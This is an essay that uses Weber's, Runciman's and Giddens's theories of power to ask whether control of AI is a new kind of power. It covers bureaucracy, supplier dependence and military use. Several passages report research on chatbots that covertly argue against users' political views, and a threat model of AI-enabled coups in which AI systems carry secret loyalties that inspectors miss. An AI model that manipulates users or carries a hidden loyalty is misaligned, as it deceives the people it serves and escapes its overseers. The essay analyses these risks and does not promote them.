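In *Weber on Stratification* (2017), Scott argues that Weber's essay on class, status and party deals with only two aspects of power, class and status. Parties are groups that form on the basis of these two and compete for power within a state or another political association. Weber covers the third aspect elsewhere, in his writing on states, authority and bureaucracy, where he analyzes the minorities who lead and command. Scott therefore thinks sociologists misread Weber when they teach class, status and party as the economic,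 social and political dimensions of stratification, as they commonly do. He thinks titles that Weber's editors supplied have added to the confusion.

The essay gives both readings some support, but Scott seems to be right. Weber put all three terms into one sentence about the distribution of power, and Scott himself described them in 2007 as three aspects of it. But Weber placed classes in the economic order and status groups in the social order, then wrote that parties live in a house of "power", without naming a third order. He added that nobody can describe the structure of parties without discussing forms of domination, which seems to point to material the essay leaves out. Party is also a different sort of concept, because a party has a goal by definition, whereas people can share a class situation without sharing a goal.

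On either reading, Weber's scheme describes how power is distributed, so no technology could be one of its categories. Applying his three terms to gunpowder or the printing press would not have identified a new source of power either. The fact that AI fits easily under class and party is therefore no evidence that AI isn't a new source of power.

Weber defined class situation by looking for a cause of people's life chances, and his essay can still help us look for one he missed. Control of AI would be such a cause if it let anyone affect other people's life chances by a route other than the market, honor or command. Access to the best models doesn't qualify so far. Most people get it through the market, by paying. The American institutions that regained Mythos 5 in June 2026 got it because the government allowed them to, which is command.

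A harder case would be a model that most banks, landlords and employers consulted, and that rated some people badly for reasons nobody had chosen. Those people would struggle to borrow, rent or get work, though no community had dishonored them and no official had given an order. Weber could still call this a class situation, because the harm would reach them through markets. But an engineer who could change the ratings would have power over all of them, perhaps without owning shares in the company or being held in special esteem. Neither class nor status describes this power. If it belongs anywhere in Weber's work, it belongs with his analysis of authority and administration, where Scott locates the third dimension.

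## Does Weber's theory of domination make AI look more distinct?

Weber's theory of domination is about people who give orders and people who carry them out. The German word is *Herrschaft*, which is also translated as "authority", "rulership" or "imperative co-ordination". Weber defined it as the probability that a given group will obey certain commands, or all commands, from a given source. Domination is therefore a special case of power. Anter notes that domination, unlike power in Weber's sense, needs the consent of the people under it.

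### Monopoly and command

In the manuscripts behind *Economy and Society*, Weber described two pure types of domination, simplified models that real cases only approach. Schwarz, a German political sociologist, quotes them in her lecture slides. One type works through a constellation of interests, especially a monopoly. If a town has only one grain merchant, people pay his price because they want bread, not because he orders them to. The other type works through authority, a power to command that comes with a duty to obey. A soldier ordered to march has to do so even when it does him no good.

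Akademie Aktuell (2005), a magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, describes domination through interests as a typical form of economic action, but Weber came to reserve the word "domination" for command and obedience. He wrote that a big bank doesn't have authority over other banks just because it can force them into a cartel. It would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders, count on obedience whatever the orders were, and supervise the results. He admitted that there are many steps between these two cases, as there are between ordinary debt and debt slavery.

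Firms and ministries that depend on a few AI suppliers are in much the same position as the smaller banks. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that customers are moving from training their own models to using general-purpose models from a small number of global providers. A government may rely heavily on a system that is worth little to its provider, which might then neglect support and security or drop the product altogether. The dependence also makes blackmail possible. The paper warns of these risks but does not measure how dependent governments already are. Steg and Imbusch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Change*, claim more broadly that AI centralizes and stabilizes the market power of already dominant companies, which would make the dependence harder to escape.

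None of this amounts to authority. A supplier can triple its price, and a ministry may have to pay, but the supplier can't tell the ministry whom to give pensions to and expect obedience. Terms of use come closer to command, because they forbid certain uses and the supplier can cut off customers who break them. Weber allowed that a free contract can create authority, as when a worker takes a job and must then follow the employer's instructions. But the worker agrees to instructions that nobody has given yet, while a customer mostly agrees to conditions it can read. If a supplier could add any condition it liked and its customers couldn't leave, the relationship would be close to command.

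In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was subject to both kinds of pressure. SpaceX, which rented chips to Anthropic, could drive a hard bargain but had no right to give it orders. The Commerce Department did give it an order, and Anthropic complied under protest. This fits Weber's definition of obedience, in which people act on a command because of the formal obligation, whatever they think of its content. Anthropic may also have feared penalties, but Weber thought such private motives don't affect the classification.

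A supplier's hold over its customers is thus ordinary economic power for Weber, as it is for Mann. But AI is an unusual product because it can do some of the work of a ministry's clerks, whereas coal only heated their offices.

### Why a ruler needs a staff

Weber thought that anyone who commands a large number of people normally needs an administrative staff, a reliable group who will carry out both general policy and specific orders. He listed habit, affection for the chief, material advantage and ideals as the staff's motives for obeying, and considered material advantage alone an unstable basis. A palace guard who serves only for wages, for example, may leave for better pay. Even all these motives together are not reliable enough, he argued, so every ruler also tries to cultivate a belief that his rule is legitimate.

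Weber distinguished three grounds for this belief. Legal authority rests on rules that people accept as valid, and they obey an official only within the powers of the office. A tax inspector can demand to see a shopkeeper's accounts but can't make him run her personal errands. Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of custom, and people obey the person custom has put in charge. That person's staff are personal retainers rather than officials. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to someone's exceptional holiness, heroism or character, as with a prophet or a war hero. Real governments mix these grounds. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was a claim to legal authority, because its force came from the office and not the person who signed it.

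In Weber's theory, the staff's belief in a ruler's legitimacy matters even when the subjects' belief doesn't. Weber noted that when a chief shares interests with his bodyguards and his subjects are helpless, he may stop even pretending to his subjects that he is legitimate. But Weber thought the basis on which the bodyguards obey the chief still had a large effect on how the regime works.

AI could make a difference to domination in Weber's sense because a model can sort benefit claims without considering the minister legitimate, and nobody has to persuade it.

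### Officials as a human machine

Under legal authority, the purest kind of staff is a bureaucracy. Its officials are full-time specialists, appointed usually after an examination, with fixed duties, a fixed salary and a place in a hierarchy. Weber considered bureaucracy technically superior to every other form of administration in precision, stability, discipline and reliability, which let the people at the top predict the results of their orders. He attributed this superiority mainly to technical knowledge, and added that officials gain further power from what they learn on the job and from their files. He thought the only alternative to bureaucracy for mass administration was administration by amateurs.

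Weber's officials don't own the means of administration, which include the buildings, equipment and money they work with. An official who quarrels with a minister leaves with only his personal belongings, whereas a medieval knight who quarreled with his lord could take his own horse and armor home. This makes a bureaucracy easy to take over. Weber observed that officials will normally go on working after a revolution, or even for an occupying enemy, so the question is always who controls the existing bureaucracy. The person nominally in charge may not, because Weber thought a trained permanent official was more likely than the cabinet minister to get his way in the long run.

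Weber developed the comparison with a machine in *Parliament and Government in Germany*, written during the First World War. He wrote that a factory machine is "congealed spirit", which gives it the power to determine the daily working lives of the people who serve it. He found the same congealed spirit in bureaucracy, a "living machine" made of specialized training, regulations and relations of obedience. He feared that the two machines were together building the housing of a future serfdom. He thought people might have to submit to it, as powerless as the slaves of ancient Egypt, if they valued nothing in public life except efficient administration.

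But the parts of Weber's living machine are people. In a debate recorded in *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, he said that no machinery in the world works as precisely or as cheaply as "this human machine". In another passage from 1909, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces in English, he complained that modern business turns every worker into a small cog who only asks how to become a bigger one.

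Weber's ideal official also has a conscience. According to *Parliament and Government in Germany*, an official who receives an order he considers wrong can and should object. If his superior insists, he is honor-bound to carry it out as if he agreed with it. So Weber expected the official to obey in the end, but only after objecting, and despite his own convictions.

### What changes when software does the work

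Weber didn't discuss machines that could do a clerk's job, but their place in his theory is fairly easy to infer from his basic definitions. He limited "action" to human behavior that has a meaning for the person doing it. He wrote that a machine can be understood only by its relation to human action, as a means or an end. His definition of discipline, which German History Intersections reproduces in German, likewise refers to prompt and automatic obedience from a number of people. By these definitions, software is a means of administration, like desks, files and telegraph lines, and can't be one of the people who obey, whatever goes on inside it.

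Weber distinguished sharply between having a person's loyalty and having control over a thing. Once a clerk's job is automated, the chief therefore needs control over a thing instead of a person's loyalty, and he can get that control through ownership, a contract or a password.

Schmitz and Bryson reach a compatible result by a different method, conceptual analysis. They use philosophers' accounts of moral agency, roughly the capacity to bear responsibility for one's actions, to test whether AI could meet the demands placed on officials in Weber's model, and conclude that it can't. Discipline in an office works because people have a lasting concern for their rank, pay and liberty. A developer can design software to respond to incentives but can just as easily switch the response off, and anyone with enough access can delete the software's memory. Philosophers who would hold AI accountable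 have suggested deleting a program that misbehaves, but Schmitz and Bryson argue that this no more holds the program responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

Officials have different moral outlooks, and some question instructions or blow the whistle. Schmitz and Bryson think these differences help keep a state stable over the long term, and that AI could reduce them if it replaces many people's judgment with the output of a few systems. Bureaucracies might then be less able to resist extreme policies, including ones that a lawful government adopts. This argument is plausible, but it needs evidence about resistance. A good test would compare how often officials challenge doubtful instructions in offices that have automated the work and in similar offices that haven't.

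A change in who makes decisions has better support. Drawing on earlier research into digital government, Schmitz and Bryson report that when agencies introduce such systems, discretion tends to move from many front-line officials to relatively few system designers and data analysts. Some of the officials who remain trust AI outputs indiscriminately, which researchers call automation bias, and may sign decisions they haven't really made.

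This shift doesn't necessarily strengthen the chief. A minister with 50 engineers instead of 5,000 clerks has fewer people to keep loyal, but each engineer is harder to replace and supervise. Weber's remark about permanent officials getting their way over ministers applies to these engineers at least as well as it did to Prussian civil servants. Their belief in legitimacy matters as much as ever, because a handful of them could stop the system or quietly alter it.

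Supervision may be weak as well. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) uses public administration theory to argue that AI agents will strain the way public bodies govern technology. These bodies are mostly Weberian bureaucracies, divided into separate units. If they have procedures for AI at all, these often consist of occasional approvals by someone outside the unit that uses it. This is a hypothesis rather than a fieldwork finding. If it is right, public bodies give software at most occasional outside approval, even when it does work for which a junior clerk would be supervised every day.

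The supplier also has some influence over the work. Models can refuse requests, and a refusal may resemble a conscientious official's objection. But the official objects because of her own convictions or her reading of the law, while the model refuses largely because of how its developer trained it, and the developer can retrain it. A ministry that rents a model therefore lets an outside company set some of the limits on what its administration will do. Weber's nearest equivalent is the owner of a mercenary army, who recruited and led troops as a business. The soldiers answered to him even when a prince had hired the whole army.

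Renting from a common supplier could also weaken a check that Weber valued. In *Parliament and Government in Germany* he warned against merging private and state bureaucracies into a single hierarchy, because separate bureaucracies can keep each other in check. If a regulator and the banks it regulates used the same model, they would still be separate organizations with separate bosses, but they might make the same mistakes, and the supplier could affect how both work.

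### Is software only a more perfect bureaucracy?

A skeptic could say that software merely completes the bureaucracy Weber described. His ideal official works "without hatred or passion", applies general rules to particular cases, leaves a written record and owns none of the equipment. Software can meet all of these conditions, and it has no career ambitions. On this view, AI is a new form of a type Weber had already classified, legal domination with a bureaucratic staff. Schmitz and Bryson broadly agree. They think public bodies should treat AI as continuing the rationalization that earlier computer systems carried forward, and they compare AI to the muscles, sinews and ligaments of an organization whose responsible members are all human.

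They also think this outcome depends on choices in design and purchasing. It requires clear lines of human accountability, and the people who use a system must be able to check that it works. They argue that people can do this without understanding the model's internal mechanics. If a program highlights where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. This seems correct for one pair of documents, but it is less reassuring for a million pairs, because the official would have to check a sample and the agency may have bought the program precisely so that nobody would have to read the documents.

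The skeptic might also point out that Weber's scheme already covers staff who never freely agreed to serve. He used the term "patrimonial bureaucracy" for a hierarchy with well-defined duties whose officials are unfree, such as slaves or dependents, and software looks like an extreme case of this. But slaves are people with their own interests and loyalties, and rulers who relied on them took a risk. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers of the sultans of Egypt, overthrew the dynasty that had bought them and ruled the country themselves. Weber's definition of domination applies to slave officials because their obedience is always uncertain to some degree. A program may also fail to do what its user wants, and future AI systems might fail dangerously, but that would be a loss of control over a means rather than disobedience in Weber's sense.

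The skeptic's reading is nearly right for most public offices in 2026. Officials who use models are still officials, and the models are part of their equipment. Weber wrote that the precision of bureaucracy depended increasingly on the railway, the telegraph and the telephone, and he didn't treat any of these as a new kind of domination. A model that drafts letters and sorts applications likewise strengthens a known form of domination, though it also moves discretion toward the people who design it.

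The reading fails if software replaces most of the staff. Several of Weber's criteria for a bureaucratic official, including personal freedom, a contract, a salary and a career, make no sense for a program. He also limited the category of bureaucracy to control through a particular kind of administrative staff. An administration with hardly any staff would therefore be something other than a bureaucracy, however reliably its software followed orders.

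Ruling through AI with few human helpers would still involve domination, provided that the public obeyed the ruler's commands. Weber wrote that ruling a considerable number of people "normally (not always)" requires a staff, which leaves open the possibility of ruling without one. The familiar cases are small, such as a parent in a household. Someone who governed a country through software would be ruling this way on a scale where Weber's theory leads us to expect a staff. His three grounds of legitimacy could still describe why citizens obeyed such a ruler, but they would no longer explain how the ruler's orders got carried out. That makes control of AI a potential new form of domination, more distinct than *Class, Status, Party* would suggest, but not a new source of power.

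Some effects of automation would fall outside Weber's concept of domination. A clerk who rejects a pension claim is obeying an order, though the pensioner isn't. If a program rejects the claim, perhaps nobody obeys an order after the engineers set it up. Nor would banks and landlords be obeying the engineer who could change the ratings they consult, since they would be following what they took to be good advice. She has power in Weber's sense, but his theory of domination covers only her employer's authority over her.

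## Does Runciman's division into production, persuasion and coercion leave room for AI as a fourth kind?

Runciman claimed that there are only three kinds of power, economic, ideological and coercive, which come from control of the means of production, persuasion and coercion respectively. The historian Perry Anderson, in his London Review of Books review of the second volume of Runciman's *Treatise*, reports that Runciman sees the three as always dependent on one another but never reducible to one another. Mann's list could in principle grow if people found a new way to organize one another, but Runciman's looks closed, so AI may only fit into Runciman's as a new form of one of the three.

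### From practices to societies

The smallest unit in Runciman's theory is a practice, a rule-governed way of behaving, such as paying people for their hours of work. Practices define roles. In *From Nature to Culture, from Culture to Society* (2001), Runciman explains that the rules bind both parties to a relationship, such as landlord and tenant, and that formal inducements and sanctions back them up. A tenant who stops paying rent loses the farm, whoever the landlord is. A role can exist while nobody fills it, as when a throne is vacant.

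Runciman used the word "systact" for a set of people whose roles give them a similar place in the distribution of power, such as a class, caste, estate or interest group. Giddens, who reviewed Runciman's book in *A hard struggle for social evolution* (1990), thought the word meant no more than "group".

A mode is one form that a kind of power takes, and a society combines modes of production, persuasion and coercion. Runciman called Western societies of his time liberal-democratic-capitalist, meaning capitalist in production, liberal in persuasion and democratic in coercion.

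Runciman modeled social change on natural selection, with practices in the place of genes. In *Social selection and imposed behaviour* (2009), he gives the example of an entrepreneur who starts hiring people for wages in an economy where merchants hand out work for families to do at home. If this gives the entrepreneur an advantage, competitors must hire wage workers too or leave the market. Similarly, if an insurer replaced its claims clerks with AI agents and cut its prices, other insurers would have to copy it or close.

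In *The Theory of Cultural and Social Selection*, Runciman argued that people who innovate deliberately still can't foresee the consequences of their discoveries. This would apply to AI companies, even though they design and test their products on purpose, whereas genes mutate blindly. Runciman's theory may not be able to predict those consequences either. In *Garry Runciman*, a memoir for the British Academy, Crouch (2026) doubts that Runciman ever solved the problem of judging only afterward which institutions were fit to survive. We can therefore use the theory to help describe what it would mean for AI to displace wage labor, but not to predict whether that will happen.

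### Is "three and only three" a discovery?

In his 2001 chapter, Runciman pictured roles as positions in a space with three axes, for economic, ideological and coercive power. A banker is far along the economic axis and a colonel far along the coercive one. A fourth kind of power would be a fourth axis. To show that we need one, someone would have to find two roles that are equal on all three axes but unequal in power. Runciman did not propose this test, but it follows from his picture.

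Any advantage from AI that works through goods, beliefs or force already counts on one of Runciman's three axes. Suppose two company heads have equally large fortunes and equally devoted followers, and neither has any armed force. One of them controls a leading AI model and gets her way more often. If she does this by threatening to cut customers off, she has more economic power than her fortune alone gives her. If her chatbot changes people's minds, she has more ideological power, and if her model can shut down an opponent's power stations, she has coercive power. In each case, the two roles were already unequal on one of the axes.

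The number three therefore seems mostly a matter of definition. According to a library abstract of *A treatise on social theory* (1989), Runciman argues that societies "are to be defined" as sets of roles whose holders compete for the means of production, persuasion and coercion. Anderson calls this division an axiom that Runciman took from Weber. The division is also common, since *An Anatomy of Power* treats Mann's separate military power as the unusual addition.

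Runciman assumed that people everywhere strive for wealth, force and prestige. Historians can check whether all three mattered in a given society, but it is much harder to show that nothing else did. People also want knowledge, for example, and a person who has it can set conditions for sharing it. Runciman mentions the Mardujarra, an Aboriginal Australian people whose older men had a monopoly on secret knowledge. They passed it on only to young men who obeyed the Law and hunted meat for them in return.

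The old men's secrets may be the closest of Runciman's examples to a company that keeps a model's weights secret. He could deny that the old men's power was a fourth kind, because their secrets brought them meat and deference, which belong on the economic and ideological axes. But he could make the same argument about anything people want, so we can learn very little about AI from the absence of a fourth kind in his theory.

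The list of modes, however, can grow. In *Social relations*, a chapter of the same volume, Runciman wrote that there is no "periodic table" of roles, partly because cultural evolution is open-ended. New practices can define new roles, and enough of them could make up a new mode. In this theory, AI can't become a fourth kind of power, but it could add new modes of production, persuasion or coercion.

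### The grid

Anderson lists the modes that Runciman identified.

| Kind of power | Modes |
|---|---|
| Economic | Serfdom, tenancy, small-holding, debt nexus, corvée (compulsory labor for a lord or state), caste, wage labor, slavery |
| Ideological | Purity and pollution, hereditary status, sacred rank, ethnicity, age-set, genealogy, occupation, charisma |
| Coercive | Conscript army, warrior aristocracy, civilian militia, magnate levies (troops raised by great lords), servile troops, volunteer professionals, alien mercenaries |

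Choosing one mode from each row gives 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 possible combinations, but Runciman found only about ten kinds of society from the first civilizations to the present, plus four that existed before states. He pointed out that some combinations are impossible and that several modes can exist side by side in one society. Anderson replies that the large gap between possible and actual kinds still needs explaining, and that Runciman doesn't seem to have noticed it. He suspects that Runciman partly abandoned his method, because Runciman named most pre-industrial types after their dominant group, such as citizens or warriors, instead of by their combination of modes.

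Adding a fourth kind of power would increase the number of possible combinations far more than adding a mode to an existing kind. A ninth economic mode would add 56 combinations to the current 448, and adding one mode to each of the three kinds would raise the total to 648. A fourth kind would multiply the total by the number of its modes, so even a kind with only two modes would double it to 896. But nearly all of the possible combinations have never occurred in history, so a new mode would not necessarily produce a new kind of society.

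### Production: wages, slavery and software

In *The Triumph of Capitalism*, Runciman defines capitalism by the terms on which people work. Employers compete for profit and recruit workers who are legally free to refuse the wages on offer, even if poverty makes refusal unrealistic. The definition applies whether the enterprise's owner is a bank, a cooperative, a pension fund or the state.

Under Runciman's definition, the mode of production need not depend on whether a few billionaires or a government owns the leading AI models. If the US government nationalized Anthropic but kept its staff on salaries and let it go on competing for customers, the company would still be part of a capitalist mode of production.

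Technology doesn't determine the mode of production either. Runciman saw no necessary connection between industry and free labor. Factory workers have sometimes been slaves or prisoners, and Scottish miners were serfs throughout the seventeenth century. Similarly, a programmer who uses an AI model at work is still a wage worker, however much more code she produces.

An AI agent that does the whole job is harder to classify, but in Runciman's scheme it is a means of production and not a party to a new labor relationship. It seems to have more in common with a slave, since it earns no wage and can't legally refuse the work. But Runciman argued in his 1986 lecture, *On the tendency of human societies to form varieties*, that societies consist of people in roles. Slavery is a relationship between a master and a slave, who both have something to gain or lose. The master has to feed the slave and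 guard against escape, and may offer the hope of freedom. A company has to supply its agents with electricity and computing capacity, as it does with its other machines. The agent's classification might change if the law ever let AI systems own property or make contracts for themselves.

AI could still bring about a new mode by making most workers unnecessary. Nearly all of the eight economic modes describe how some people get work from others, or a share of what they produce. If the owners of AI could produce almost everything with a tiny staff, most other people would be neither their employees nor their serfs. Some might rent models to run small businesses, much as tenants rent land, and some might live on shares, a little like smallholders. But if most people lived on payments from the state, none of the eight modes would describe the economy well.

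This is a good argument for calling control of AI a new form of economic power in the future, but not now. Runciman held that a transition to capitalism is complete only when observers of every theoretical persuasion can agree that wage labor dominates the whole economy. Some builders in ancient Rome and grape pickers in medieval France worked for wages, yet neither society was capitalist. Similarly, a few companies staffed mostly by AI agents would not amount to a new mode of production. In 2026, most workers in rich countries still work for wages.

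### Persuasion: what the experiments found

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Few organizations have ever been in regular contact with so many people. If these companies could change their users' beliefs at will, a handful of executives would have enormous ideological power.

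The most extensive laboratory evidence of AI persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model for about nine minutes on average. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

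A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Two similarly sized versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had refined differently after the initial training were 3.5 points apart. Personal information about the user never added more than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of apparent facts, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

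These results suggest that the power to persuade depends more on the ability to shape a model's behavior than on owning the largest model. Others besides the leading companies have that ability. Hackenburg and colleagues gave extra training to a small model that anyone can download, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9 and made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

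AI persuasion may change people's behavior as well as their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior, and its measures included donating a bonus payment. But in such experiments the researchers ensure that the persuasive conversation happens, whereas a company whose users mostly want recipes or help with a spreadsheet first has to turn the conversation to politics.

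In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They built a chatbot that offered two recent models and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

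The eight weeks of stealth moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point under stealth, which was too imprecise an estimate to distinguish from zero, compared with 21 points after the open conversation. The main reason for the gap seems to be that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group, although the researchers had chosen the subject partly because it is easy to work into other topics.

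Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their argument is persuasive in the case of a company that slips opinions into answers about other things. Blunter methods are easier to notice. In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, became notorious for bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments.

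But a company can also influence what people talk about. To increase exposure, the researchers added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics for conversation. Three weeks later, the share of the stealth group that had encountered the subject had risen to 60 percent. Newspaper editors have the same power when they choose the front page. The experiment can't show how far this power changes opinions, because every group received the same stories and suggestions. It also covered only one issue and lasted eight weeks, while a company could continue for much longer.

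Control of a popular chatbot is thus control of a means of persuasion, much like owning a newspaper. That does not by itself make it a new mode, because Runciman's ideological modes describe why some people defer to others. People may defer to those of noble birth in one society and to those they consider ritually pure in another. A woman who changes her mind about basic income after talking to a chatbot has not begun to defer to anyone.

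In *Social Evolutionism*, Runciman (1999) admitted that he had not explored in any detail how personal influence relates to institutional power, which leaves a gap in his scheme. A chatbot combines the two, since each conversation resembles one with a well-informed friend, but one company sets the terms of hundreds of millions of conversations. AI would add a ninth ideological mode only if people ranked one another by it. No society does this yet, but it might happen if employers, schools and neighbors all came to treat a model's rating as the measure of a person's worth.

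### Coercion: who does the fighting?

Runciman distinguishes his seven coercive modes by who fights and on what terms, not by which weapons they use. A conscript army that replaces its muskets with machine guns is still a conscript army. For the same reason, most military uses of AI have so far left the mode unchanged.

Newsweek reported in November, for example, that an AI-enabled system called Maven, from the software company Palantir, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American campaign against Iran in 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. The Pentagon had released no findings by late November, and Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

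Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. So a company with a great deal of control over how its model behaved could not say what the model had done in a war. The coercive power belonged to the American armed forces, whose members are volunteer professionals. The armed forces still held that power even if they used it badly by relying too heavily on the software.

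Forces that fought without soldiers would be different. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group might use AI to seize a state. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that inspectors failed to find. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computer networks.

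An automated army would not fit any of the seven modes, so Runciman would have good reason to add an eighth. Conscripts serve because the law makes them, and they may share the opinions of the crowd they are told to fire on. Mercenaries serve for pay and can change sides for better pay. Servile troops have no choice about joining, but they can rebel. Autonomous weapons are not conscripted, hired or enslaved, and the size of the force would depend on factories and computing capacity, not on how many people would enlist.

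The case for a new mode seems somewhat stronger in coercion than in production, because a coup is quick and may require only a modest force, whereas wage labor would have to decline across an entire economy. But Davidson and colleagues are describing a risk, and no army today could do without its soldiers.

Secret loyalties would also be a problem for Runciman, who attached power to roles. A general has coercive power because of her rank, and her successor will inherit it. An engineer who secretly built the army's AI weapons to obey him would have coercive power that no role gave him, and his successor could not inherit it without learning the secret. Until he used it, he would seem to rank no higher on the coercive axis than any other engineer.

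If he did use it, he would presumably want a formal position, and Runciman's theory would apply again. In 2001 Runciman retold Herodotus's legend of Deioces, who won a reputation among the Medes for settling disputes. Once people depended on him, he refused to continue unless they gave him a palace and armed guards, and so he became their first king. The story is a myth, but Runciman thought many ambitious people had gained a monopoly of force in comparable ways. A company whose models a government could no longer do without might be able to make similar demands.

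### Would AI change the stage instead?

Two of Anderson's criticisms of Runciman bear on AI. The first is that societies consist of more than power. Anderson argues that raising children, making goods and giving meaning to life are not merely by-products of who dominates whom. He was amused that Runciman, himself a leading industrialist, called exchange the fundamental economic practice, even though goods must be made before they can be exchanged. Runciman did count cooperation as part of power, but according to Anderson he soon forgot about it.

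Anderson thought Runciman was right to separate economic, ideological and coercive power but wrong to treat history as nothing more than their interplay. That view is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to understand AI. A model that helps chemists find a new antibiotic could save many lives without changing who can command whom, and Runciman's three axes might capture only the drug company's profits. But Anderson's criticism doesn't identify a fourth kind of power.

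Anderson's other criticism is more fundamental. Runciman's fourteen types of society are supposed to differ in how they distribute power, yet they follow an economic order. One type belongs to hunter-gatherers, three to early farmers and herders, the ancient and medieval types to developed agriculture, and a "bourgeois" type to early commerce. The last four (liberal-democratic capitalist, authoritarian, state socialist and racist) belong to industrial nation-states. Anderson concludes that an economic sequence underlies the classification, and he asks whether this sequence might explain more than the types do.

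Runciman partly acknowledged the sequence. In his *Preface* he says that he wants to know which kinds of society are possible "at a given stage of evolution", which assumes that there are stages. But he did not treat what moves a society from one stage to the next as a kind of power. Anderson's complaint is strongest where Runciman grouped societies from different stages together. For example, he classified both medieval France and several nineteenth-century Latin American states as feudal, although an industrial revolution had taken place in between.

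AI might make new types of society possible without adding a fourth kind of power. Industry is the precedent, as it was for Mann's sources. It made four previously impossible types of society possible, and people in all four still competed over production, persuasion and coercion. Runciman evidently expected a lot of continuity. His last book, as Crouch describes it, imagines Daniel Defoe, who toured Britain in the early eighteenth century, returning to England in the late twentieth. Runciman thought Defoe would be astonished by the machines but would recognize many of the practices.

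Giddens was less sure that such continuity holds. In his review he argued that modern industrial civilization is more than another stage of social evolution, because it cut people off so sharply from earlier ways of life. If he was right about industry, someone comparing a society run largely by AI with the societies of 2026 might find that Runciman's categories still apply but are unhelpful, much as "feudal" applied to both medieval knights and presidents in the age of railroads.

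A change of stage comes closest to the third of the four possible answers about distinctness, that AI strengthens several known kinds of power without being one itself. It differs in that it would also make new combinations of the old kinds possible. There is still little evidence of such a change, since people in 2026 work, defer and fight on much the same terms as they did ten years earlier.

A new stage also would not determine who held power. Runciman thought that capitalist production could coexist with very different modes of persuasion and coercion, and gave Iran and China in the 1990s as models for possible combinations. Sweden, the Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa all had power stations, steelworks and railroads, though different groups held power in each.

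## Is AI an allocative or an authoritative resource in Giddens's sense?

Giddens distinguished allocative resources, such as a steelworks, from authoritative resources, such as the means of directing the people who work in it. Most of what an AI company controls fits easily into one category or the other. A machine that does work managers used to get done by giving people orders is harder to classify.

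### Things and people

In *The Nation-State and Violence*, Giddens (1985) defined power more broadly than Weber did, as "transformative capacity", the ability to intervene in events and alter them. Everyone has some of this power. A clerk who takes a long lunch, for example, makes the line at her window grow. To explain the power of a bank or a ministry, Giddens added the concept of resources, which people draw on when they act.

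In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens (1984) says that allocative resources come from control of material products or of parts of the material world. In the book's glossary, he adds that they derive from human domination over nature. Authoritative resources come from coordinating what human agents do. A year later, Giddens described them as means of dominion over "the activities of human beings themselves". Both descriptions of authoritative resources refer to humans, which matters a good deal for classifying AI.

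The 1984 book also lists three items under each heading. The allocative resources are the material features of the environment, such as ores and rivers; the means of production, including tools and technology; and the goods people make with them. The first authoritative resource is the organization of time and space, as when a school sets a timetable and assigns classrooms. The second is what Giddens called the production and reproduction of the body, meaning the way people live and work together, as recruits do when an army houses, feeds and drills them. The third is the organization of life chances, meaning people's opportunities to develop and express themselves. An examination board has this resource when it decides who goes to college.

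Giddens treated neither allocative nor authoritative resources as more basic. He rejected Marx's view that the growth of material production drives history, and argued that collecting and storing information was very often the main means of generating material wealth. For example, a good harvest can support officials only after somebody organizes the collection of grain. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't assume that whoever has the most chips has the most power. In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens also called resources media through which people exercise power, so a warehouse of unused chips is only a potential advantage.

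### How authority accumulates

A stock of authority is harder to define than a stock of gold, which a ruler can count. Giddens named four things that build up such a stock, and listed surveillance first.

Giddens used "surveillance" in two senses. One is the accumulation of coded information that an administrator can use to manage the people it describes, as a tax collector uses a tax roll. Storage matters as much as collection. Writing let officials keep far more information than they could remember, and by the 1980s tapes and discs had increased the amount again. The other sense is direct supervision, as when a foreman watches a production line. Supervision works best in enclosed places where people spend much of their day, such as factories, offices and prisons. Before modern states, rulers could rarely keep it up outside cities, although Chinese governments had informers and the medieval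 Church had its local priests. The two kinds of surveillance often go together, because a supervisor with a worker's file can compare what she sees today with last month's figures.

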